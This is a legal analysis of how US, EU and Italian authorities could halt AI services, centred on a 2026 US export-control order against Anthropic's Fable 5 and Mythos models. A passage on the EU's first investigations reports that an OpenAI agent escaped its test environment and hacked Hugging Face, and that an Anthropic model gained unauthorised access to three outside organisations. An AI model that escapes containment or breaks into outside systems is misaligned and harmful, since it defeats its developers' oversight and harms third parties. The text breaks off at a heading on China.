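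Commerce itself had taken this view of hosted software for 17 years, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies across the industry relied on. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the Regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Under the opinions, a company could also host software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely without exporting anything, provided they could not download the program or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

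The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June, more than two weeks after Lutnick's letter, which was based on the opposite view. An agency can change how it interprets its rules, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons, particularly when businesses have relied on the old interpretation. As far as published accounts show, Lutnick did neither in his letter.

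The Harvard essay mentions another possible defence for Anthropic, that the Regulations exempt software already distributed widely. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the company's case. If using Fable 5 doesn't transfer the model to anyone, then its use by millions of people doesn't distribute it either. Anthropic could plead the two as alternatives, but the argument about release is much stronger.

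### Outputs as exports

The advisory opinions assume that the user of a hosted program receives no controlled technology. This assumption is safe for payroll software but less safe for an AI model that can explain how to break into a computer network.

Rozenshtein's argument for the government starts with the model's output. The Regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and those items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a user in Toronto the missing steps for building such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology. It would plainly have reached a foreign person, so Commerce would not need to interpret "release" broadly. This theory also matches officials' concern about what the model could produce.

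It does not match the letter they sent. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, and he did not identify any outputs, or any controlled items that the outputs would help someone build. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay both point out that he identified no items, a serious omission because information counts as technology under this definition only in relation to some item. The Harvard essay also objects that answers nobody has asked for do not exist yet, so blocking them in advance means controlling "potential access", which the bureau had said was not a release.

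The theory also covers much less than the order did. Most requests to a general-purpose model have nothing to do with any controlled item. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, the government has to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them, and Rozenshtein accepts that the blanket ban depends on this disputed point. An order based on outputs would have had to list the kinds of answer it covered, so Anthropic would have known what to block and might have been able to keep the rest of the service running.

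Mayer Brown thinks Commerce may have intended its letter narrowly, to target the models' offensive outputs and not to claim authority over AI models in general. On the broader reading, a company could need a licence to offer foreigners any cloud product that gives AI-generated answers, or to use foreign engineers to maintain its own AI systems. Security companies would be especially exposed, since tools that find software flaws for defenders can also help attackers.

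### Distillation

The government could also argue that a user who collects enough answers can extract the model after all. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of copying its models' capabilities this way. This worry may have contributed to the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, connects the reports about a China-linked group's access to Mythos with a fear that an adversary would distil or reverse-engineer the model, though he notes that the account had a single source.

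The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can, with a lot of effort, reconstruct something like the source code from object code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to count as a release. The comparison is imperfect because distillation produces a new model with some of the original's abilities, which may be all that matters to a military user. But distillation takes a very large number of queries, so even if a court accepted the distillation argument, it would support restricting only heavy or suspicious users. It would do little to justify cutting off someone who sends ten questions a day.

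### Acting before the facts are in

Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, which is the most persuasive reason for stopping a model first and examining it later. If Commerce had waited for proof that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, the proof might have arrived after the damage. He contrasts imposing a control only when a model adds to what adversaries can already do with imposing one whenever a model has a sensitive capability, whether or not others have it too. Anthropic's defence that weaker models could do the same things works only under the first approach.

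Only one of the letter's two legal grounds comes close to requiring the agencies to consider what a control would add. Under section 4817, they must look at foreign development of the technology and at whether controls would limit its spread. Section 744.22(b), the military-intelligence provision, has no such test. It requires an unacceptable risk of diversion, which a government could reasonably find on incomplete evidence, even if a similar tool were available elsewhere. That makes it the better basis for an emergency order, at least one confined to the countries it lists.

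An emergency can justify acting on thin evidence of danger, but it does not change whether chatting with a hosted model counts as an export. If the law has a gap there, Congress has to fill it.

Commerce also had a more orderly option once the first few days had passed. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, in which the bureau could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. This would show every developer where the threshold lay and settle whether such a model is a controlled item, but it would not solve the problem of access.

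### Remote access in Congress and at Commerce

Members of Congress had been trying to fill the gap for some time. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the list of things Commerce can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, gave examples of what the bill would let Commerce restrict, including access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which fairly describes the government's worry about Mythos.

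If access to a hosted model was already an export, the bill was largely unnecessary, so it is useful but limited evidence against the June order. The debate was mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Gabe Amo, who led for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, so it may have done so implicitly. Courts are also usually wary of using a later Congress's opinions to interpret an earlier Congress's law.

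Commerce would have been in a much stronger position if the bill had been law in June. Baumgartner told the House that the bill concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition in the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access by any "foreign person" and lists no countries. The Commerce Secretary would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The model would still have to be an item under the Act, so the argument over whether a whole model counts as "technology" would remain. The bill also requires the Secretary to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but as worded, this duty might not apply to a letter to a single company.

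The previous December, two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The House version then stalled, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still showed it with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. The order to Anthropic did not persuade legislators that Commerce already had the power. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, because they thought export controls did not adequately cover remote use of American chips. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to Commerce, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

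In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule that addresses remote access by controlling advanced chips. Since 19 November, a company has needed a licence to export these chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence before it starts supplying that much computing power to such firms.

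The rule restricts remote access by attaching conditions to physical goods that Commerce undoubtedly controls. If officials had been confident in the theory behind the June letter, they could have declared that remote access was itself an export. They may have preferred the route that was easiest to defend in court, but that preference would also suggest some doubt about the theory. According to Wiley Rein, the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The rule does not change the legal status of access to hosted models, and because it deleted the entry for weights, the control list now covers less related to AI models than it did in June.

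### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, brought the only known court challenge to the order. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and it sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company could never regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

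Legion was well placed to sue because its software team included Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had cut off only foreign nationals. The government could not have successfully argued that Legion's loss came from Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone, though it could have made that argument against a customer with an all-American staff.

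Legion LegalTech mainly argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. Anthropic had gone to court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label but took no part in this case. When reporters asked about the suit, the company pointed them to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. At the time, it was negotiating with the officials who would decide when its models could return.

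Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case once access was back. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The episode lasted 18 days, and Legion did not file until 11 of them had passed. Bloomberg published the letter only on the fourth day, so before then outsiders could not tell which powers they would be challenging. A court can issue an emergency injunction within days, but it usually takes months to reach a considered ruling on what counts as an export. The government can also end a case like this at any point by restoring access, since a court will not normally decide a dispute that no longer affects the plaintiff.

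Hoefer worried that individual enforcement actions would gradually become something like a rule before anyone had debated one. An order that officials withdraw before a judge can review it adds to that risk, because Commerce can keep its legal theory without having to defend it. US courts can still hear a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Kessler's warning in July that his bureau could still restrict models might have helped Legion argue for that exception if it had continued its case.

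## What other powers could the US government use to stop an AI service quickly?

Outside export control, no federal law clearly lets officials stop an American company's AI service to Americans within hours on their own authority. Most of the powers that work that quickly require a foreign connection or a war, or cover only the government's own use of a product. The clear legal way to stop an American company from serving its domestic customers is to go to court. Officials can also ask the company to act, as they did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

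| Power | What triggers it | How soon it can take effect | Does it reach an American company's service to Americans? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat mainly from abroad | The same day | Only where a foreigner has an interest in the property involved | Federal courts |
| Rules on foreign-adversary technology | An unacceptable risk from technology linked to a country such as China or Russia | Usually months | No, without such a link | Federal courts |
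| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | The same day | Perhaps, by closing network facilities | Federal courts |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need for goods or services | Days | Yes, but to redirect supply | Federal courts |
| Injunction sought by the Federal Trade Commission or a state | Evidence that the company is breaking the law | Days or weeks | Yes | A judge, before it takes effect |
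| Federal cybersecurity directive | A threat to civilian agencies' systems | Hours or days | No, only agencies' own use | Federal courts, rarely |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A risk that someone could tamper with a product the government uses | The same day | No, only government contracts | Federal courts, afterwards |
| Request without an order | Nothing | As soon as the company agrees | Yes | In practice, nobody |

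### Emergency economic powers

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Chief Justice John Roberts sets out its conditions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about President Trump's tariffs. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He can then regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can block them while officials are still investigating.

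The requirement to declare an emergency hardly delays a president. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than 40 years ago. In 2015 Barack Obama declared one over cyberattacks from abroad, and his successors renewed it, so an order about foreign hackers might not need a new declaration.

A ban on serving foreigners would have fitted IEEPA more easily than export control law. In June, Commerce had to treat answering a foreigner's question as an export. IEEPA covers transactions more generally, and the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so a ban under IEEPA might well have led to the same total shutdown.

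An order to stop serving Americans would be much harder to defend. When someone in Ohio asks an American company's model a question, no foreigner has an obvious interest in anything involved. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but that theory would put nearly every large American company under the president's emergency powers.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news feeds. Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. The Harvard essay calls IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for the June order than export control, partly because of this exemption and partly because the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

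It is unclear whether the exemption protects an AI model. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the exemption covered both Fable 5 and the model's answers. But the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that exists at the time of the deal, and a model's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. The government could therefore reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover answers, though its argument would be weaker for the finished model.

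The tariff ruling of 20 February 2026 does little to limit the use of IEEPA to cut off a service. The Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs because they are taxes, which differ in kind from the powers it grants. The majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of those powers.

Another part of Roberts's opinion could cause the government more trouble. He wrote that the lack of any precedent for such a broad power counted against the president. He also wrote that the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, applies to emergency laws too. Only two other justices joined that part, so it does not bind lower courts, and Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. A company fighting the first IEEPA shutdown of an American AI model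 would still quote it. The company might wait a long time for a ruling, though, since the first of the tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Court ruled.

### Technology from foreign adversaries

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed under IEEPA in 2019, lets the Commerce Department ban technology made or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Commerce used it in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Companies normally get 30 days to respond to an initial decision, so the process is slow.

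The Harvard essay points out that the order targets imports, so it would suit a Chinese company's hosted model with many American users. Fable 5 is an American product, and the government feared that foreigners would misuse it, so Commerce would have had to use an order about imports to restrict what was effectively an export.

### Wartime and industrial powers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down the internet. Once the president has proclaimed a war or a threat of war involving the United States, he may close "any facility or station for wire communication" if he thinks national security requires it, even if the facility has nothing to do with the war. He may close radio stations in any national emergency, but that power is little use against a data centre connected by cable.

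Congress wrote this law for telephone and telegraph networks, and no president is known to have used it against an internet service. The government would have to argue that a data centre running a model is a facility for wire communication, though it is at least as natural to call it a customer of such a facility. Even if the argument succeeded, closing a cloud company's data centre would also cut off every other business that used it. The government could reduce the damage by threatening closure and letting the company withdraw the model itself.

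The Defense Production Act, most of which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate goods, services and facilities. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or to stop using a facility for a particular purpose, which comes close to a withdrawal. But the regulations reserve these orders for cases where giving defence orders priority would not secure enough supply, or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. A government short of computing power could perhaps use the act to take over the machines that run a chatbot, but it would have a weak case if its only complaint was that the chatbot was dangerous.

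In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose, warning that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records the threat.

### Injunctions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can sue a company that treats consumers unfairly or deceives them. If it has reason to believe a violation is under way or about to happen, it can ask a federal judge for a temporary order, which may come within days. The FTC doesn't need a foreign connection or an emergency to act. It can also get remedies that stop the use of an AI product. In a 2023 settlement, for example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

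To show unfairness, the FTC must prove that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This would have been difficult to prove with the Amazon jailbreak, because the government would have had to explain what Fable 5 added beyond what weaker models could already do. Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks at launch would have weakened a claim of deception. Someone should arguably answer these questions before the government cuts off hundreds of millions of people, but answering them takes time, and officials may be unwilling to disclose the intelligence behind their concern.

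State attorneys general can seek similar injunctions under their states' consumer laws. A company might be able to comply by blocking users only in that state, as OpenAI once blocked users in Italy. That would protect few people from a hacker who could use the model from somewhere else.

### The government's own systems

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product immediately. Its directives do not bind private companies, state governments or the Pentagon. In the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the president told CISA to issue directives for civilian federal systems within 30 days. The order included separate instructions for Pentagon and other national security systems. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks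 and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

The government can stop its own agencies from using a product very quickly. At 3:47 pm on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, Trump posted an instruction for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Most of the agencies that issued orders did so within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the platform that supplies AI models to other agencies, and the federal personnel office blocked it. Private customers could keep using Claude.

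### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Hegseth went further than Trump in a post about an hour later. He ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Many large American companies do some business with the military, so this ban would have been much closer to a withdrawal than an ordinary change of supplier would be.

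The law he cited, 10 U.S.C. 3252, was far narrower. It lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems but gives it no power over contractors' other business. The government abandoned the wider ban in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers accepted that contractors could use Claude for civilian work, and that a designation under this law did not even stop them from using Claude as an ordinary tool to write software for a military system.

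The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon had no switch like the one Anthropic had for Fable 5, so it gave its own staff 180 days to remove the military's copies.

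Judge Rita Lin, of the California court, suspended the measures about a month after they began and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had not given it a hearing first. The government had also dropped its claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. She was particularly struck that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

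The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that this law gives a company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict.

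The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that good intentions make no difference under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic has no remote switch, it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

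Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so this reading gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude any developer whose restrictions it dislikes. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception. She similarly warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings do not formally conflict because they concern different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and saw no urgency that excused the lack of a hearing. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and held that the need for speed allowed it to notify Anthropic and hear its response afterwards.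 Michael's email makes the urgency hard to believe.

A government defending an emergency withdrawal would still cite the September ruling for the principle that it may act first and hear the company later. That argument might fail, because the Pentagon was choosing what to buy and Anthropic kept its other customers. An order that takes a model away from everyone would do much wider harm.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive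 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Requests without an order

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June asks agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

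The order does not authorise compulsory licensing and has no procedure for recalling a model that the public already uses. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form" but notes how much government apparatus it creates. The order preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department did not contradict it by sending Anthropic a compulsory letter ten days later.

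Agencies had until 1 August to set the system up, so officials were improvising in June. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at their request. Mayer Brown quotes an announcement that must be OpenAI's, though it doesn't name the company. The developer said it was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", and called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the coming weeks.

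A request can work faster than any of the legal powers because officials don't have to declare an emergency, find a statute that fits or assemble evidence for a judge. It can cover American users as easily as foreign ones. It can also be more precise, since the developer can help design limits that its systems can enforce.

A company can refuse a voluntary request, as Anthropic did on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also suggests that Congress consider how the order to Anthropic affects the industry's compliance. Developers will probably agree to requests more often now that they know what happened to Anthropic after it refused, but their agreement will be less voluntary.

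A request weakens accountability because it may leave no government decision to challenge. Lutnick's letter named its legal grounds, so members of Congress could question it and Legion LegalTech could sue. A business that OpenAI left out of its first group of partners had no government decision to take to court, because formally the choice was OpenAI's. Such a business can't rely on the executive order either, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights.

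A court can review a government request that officials have backed with threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. But that ruling protects speech, and a request to hold back a model because of its hacking ability is not obviously aimed at anyone's views. The developer would be best placed to prove a threat, but it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the officials who will review its next model.

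## Which powers do the European Union and other governments have?

Under European Union law, officials can demand that a company take an AI model off the market because of the risks it poses. The US government had no such law in June 2026. The EU procedure is slow, though, and most of the companies that make the leading models are American. The European orders that have interrupted a chatbot came from Italy's privacy regulator, which acted within days under data-protection law.

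### How the EU can have a model withdrawn

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to European Commission guidance, the rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 88, which *EU AI Act* reproduces, only the Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce these rules, though national regulators may ask it to act against a model. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

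The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US order, so it could not have used them when Fable 5 came out. They begin a year later for models that were on sale before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The steps are in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and the penalties in its *Article 101*.

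| Step | What the Commission can do | Time the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | A deadline stated in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | A deadline for giving access, stated in each decision |
| Dialogue (Article 93, optional) | Negotiate with the company and make its promises binding | No limit |
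| Measures (Article 93) | Request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Normally at least ten working days for the company to respond first |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 21 days for the company to answer preliminary findings |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, sets no maximum length for any step. Officials set each deadline by weighing the company's right to be heard against the need to move quickly, and they can extend it if the company gives good reasons.

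The ten working days come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs how officials take unsafe products off sale. According to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, AI developers have the same procedural rights as the makers of those products. Officials must therefore also state the exact grounds for a measure, which Lutnick did not do in his letter to Anthropic. In an urgent case, they can act first and hear the company's response soon afterwards.

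Evaluation is the most intrusive step. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. The Commission could therefore run the kind of test that was missing from the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak, though doing so would take longer than an afternoon.

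Article 93 does not make clear how much the Commission must prove before it requests a withdrawal. Before asking a company to reduce a risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A request for withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to every measure in the article. A literal reading would let the Commission have a model withdrawn without testing it, yet require a full evaluation for a milder measure. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law expects officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

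The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which means stopping further supply, and recalling it, which means getting back or disabling what customers already have. The difference matters for an open-weight model, because the Commission could stop the developer from offering new downloads but nobody could disable the existing copies. It matters little for a hosted model, because the developer supplies the model each time it answers a request, so stopping supply also cuts off existing customers.

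Formally, the Commission only requests these measures, but a company that intentionally or negligently refuses risks a fine under Article 101. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company could pay the fine, or it could leave the European market, which would also achieve the withdrawal the Commission requested.

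### The urgent route

The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allows faster action. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation sets no minimum notice for interim measures, so in principle the Commission could act in a day.

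Before using its fast power, the Commission must make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company seems, on a first look, to have broken the AI Act. The US government needed no such finding in June. If the Commission had received Amazon's report that week with these powers in force, it would have had to argue that Anthropic had neglected its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But Anthropic had tested its safeguards extensively before launch, and a jailbreak that appears after such testing may show that the model is dangerous without showing that the company broke the law. The fast power is therefore weakest when a careful company has a dangerous model. The slower route under Article 93 does not clearly require any fault.

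A company could also argue that the Commission had no right to create the power. Legislators wrote interim measures directly into the EU's two big laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention them. Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and an immediate ban on a product seems to go further than that. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows withdrawal and that the regulation only settles when it may happen. That seems reasonable, although the regulation provides for orders, while Article 93 refers to requests.

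The penalty for disobeying an interim order is also uncertain, because Article 101 does not list disobedience among the failures that can lead to a fine. The Commission would probably have to fine the company for the suspected infringement behind the order, and it would first have to prove that infringement.

### The first investigations

The Commission's first known use of its powers concerns AI agents that escaped from tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen,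 the commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone out. She said they covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Eight weeks later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had "only sent requests for information", according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. No formal proceedings had begun as of 6 December. This shows how long the ordinary first step can take, but it is a poor guide to how the Commission would act in an emergency, because the breaches had stopped being one some time earlier.

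Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that phrase as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes and breaks into a real company hardly fits that definition, even though it is acting in the real world.

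Bloomberg's sources gave a better argument for the Commission, which is that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the exemption covered everything before launch. The companies can answer that the duty applies only to firms whose model is already on the market, and so not to a model still in testing. The outcome may depend largely on which models were involved and whether customers could already use them.

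Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be an odd remedy. It would stop Europeans from using a model, but the developer could still test the next one in California, where another agent could escape and attack a European company.

### Data-protection orders

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT more than three years before the Commission had any power over AI models. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a national authority can temporarily or permanently restrict or ban a company's processing of personal data. A complete ban in effect shuts down a chatbot, because it cannot answer people without processing what they type.

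Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in the service exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for training models on it, sometimes produced false information about real people, and did not check users' ages. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. The order covered only ChatGPT and not the models behind it, so Italians could still use similar technology through Microsoft's Bing.

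On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain its use of data, rely on a proper legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce real age checks. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to return on 28 April. Economists have since used the four-week gap to measure what Italian users and businesses lost. Anthropic had no such list of conditions in June 2026.

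The Garante moved just as fast against DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January it asked what personal data the company collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and banned the company from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect and no end date.

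By then, the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but doesn't affect the website or copies already on people's phones, and DeepSeek had also published its model's weights. OpenAI had disagreed with the Garante but obeyed it, while DeepSeek denied that the Garante had any authority. The same legal power therefore produced a clean cutoff of ChatGPT but only a partial one of DeepSeek. The Garante could also negotiate with OpenAI over the terms of ChatGPT's return, which is harder to do with a company that says it never operated in Italy.

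Italy could act alone against ChatGPT in 2023 partly because OpenAI was not established in the EU. When a company is established in an EU country, the GDPR normally puts that country's data protection authority in charge. OpenAI has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator would now usually lead. Under Article 66, another national authority can still take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, which would have been long enough to cover the ChatGPT order.

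Privacy law is poorly suited to many of the AI dangers that worry governments. For example, a hacker who asks a model to find flaws in software may involve nobody's personal data except his own. The Garante could probably find some privacy violation at most AI companies and use it to stop a model it feared for other reasons, but its conditions for allowing the model to return would also have to concern privacy. None of the conditions it set for ChatGPT in 2023 made the model less capable of anything dangerous.

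### China

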